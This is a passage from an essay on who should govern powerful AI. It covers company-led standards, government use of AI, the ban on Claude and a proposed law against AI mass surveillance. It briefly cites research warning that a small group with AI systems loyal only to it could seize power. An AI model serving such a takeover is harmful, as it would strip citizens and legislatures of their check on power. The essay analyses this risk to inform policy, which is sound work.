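The leading companies may also gain power over the whole industry's rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to plan their own standards authority, and that Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without the government. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) fears that if governments back a slowdown of AI, the same small circle could become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. A regulator should consult the companies, because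 they know things about their models that nobody else knows. But it should also be able to overrule them, and to hire enough experts of its own to judge when that is necessary.

### When the government has the model

Someone who distrusts AI companies may want the state to take over. Elected governments have a better claim than companies do to decide how much danger a country should accept. But they also have police, prisons and armies, so they can do more harm with a powerful AI model than any company could.

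Rulers have always needed other people's help to abuse their power. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize control in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed. An AI system that flew drones or read everyone's messages might not refuse such orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues warn that a small group, such as officials or a company's executives, could seize power if it had AI systems loyal only to it, or if it alone had access to the most capable systems.

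The dispute over Claude gives some reason to worry about officials. Hegseth promised that the military would use AI only for lawful purposes, yet Lin found that he and Trump broke the law when they punished a company for criticising them. The Washington court disagreed about the label it reviewed, but a government that wants people to trust it with AI should not leave courts divided over whether it acted lawfully. When Trump banned Claude, he wrote, "WE will decide the fate of our Country." In a democracy, those decisions must also involve a legislature that can say no to the president.

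Congress could settle much of the dispute by forbidding the government to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a law would protect people better than a clause in Anthropic's contract, because it would still apply if the Pentagon switched to another supplier. It would also address the complaint about unelected executives, since elected legislators would set the limit. Parnell said the military had no interest in this kind of surveillance, so the law wouldn't prevent anything the Pentagon says it wants to do.
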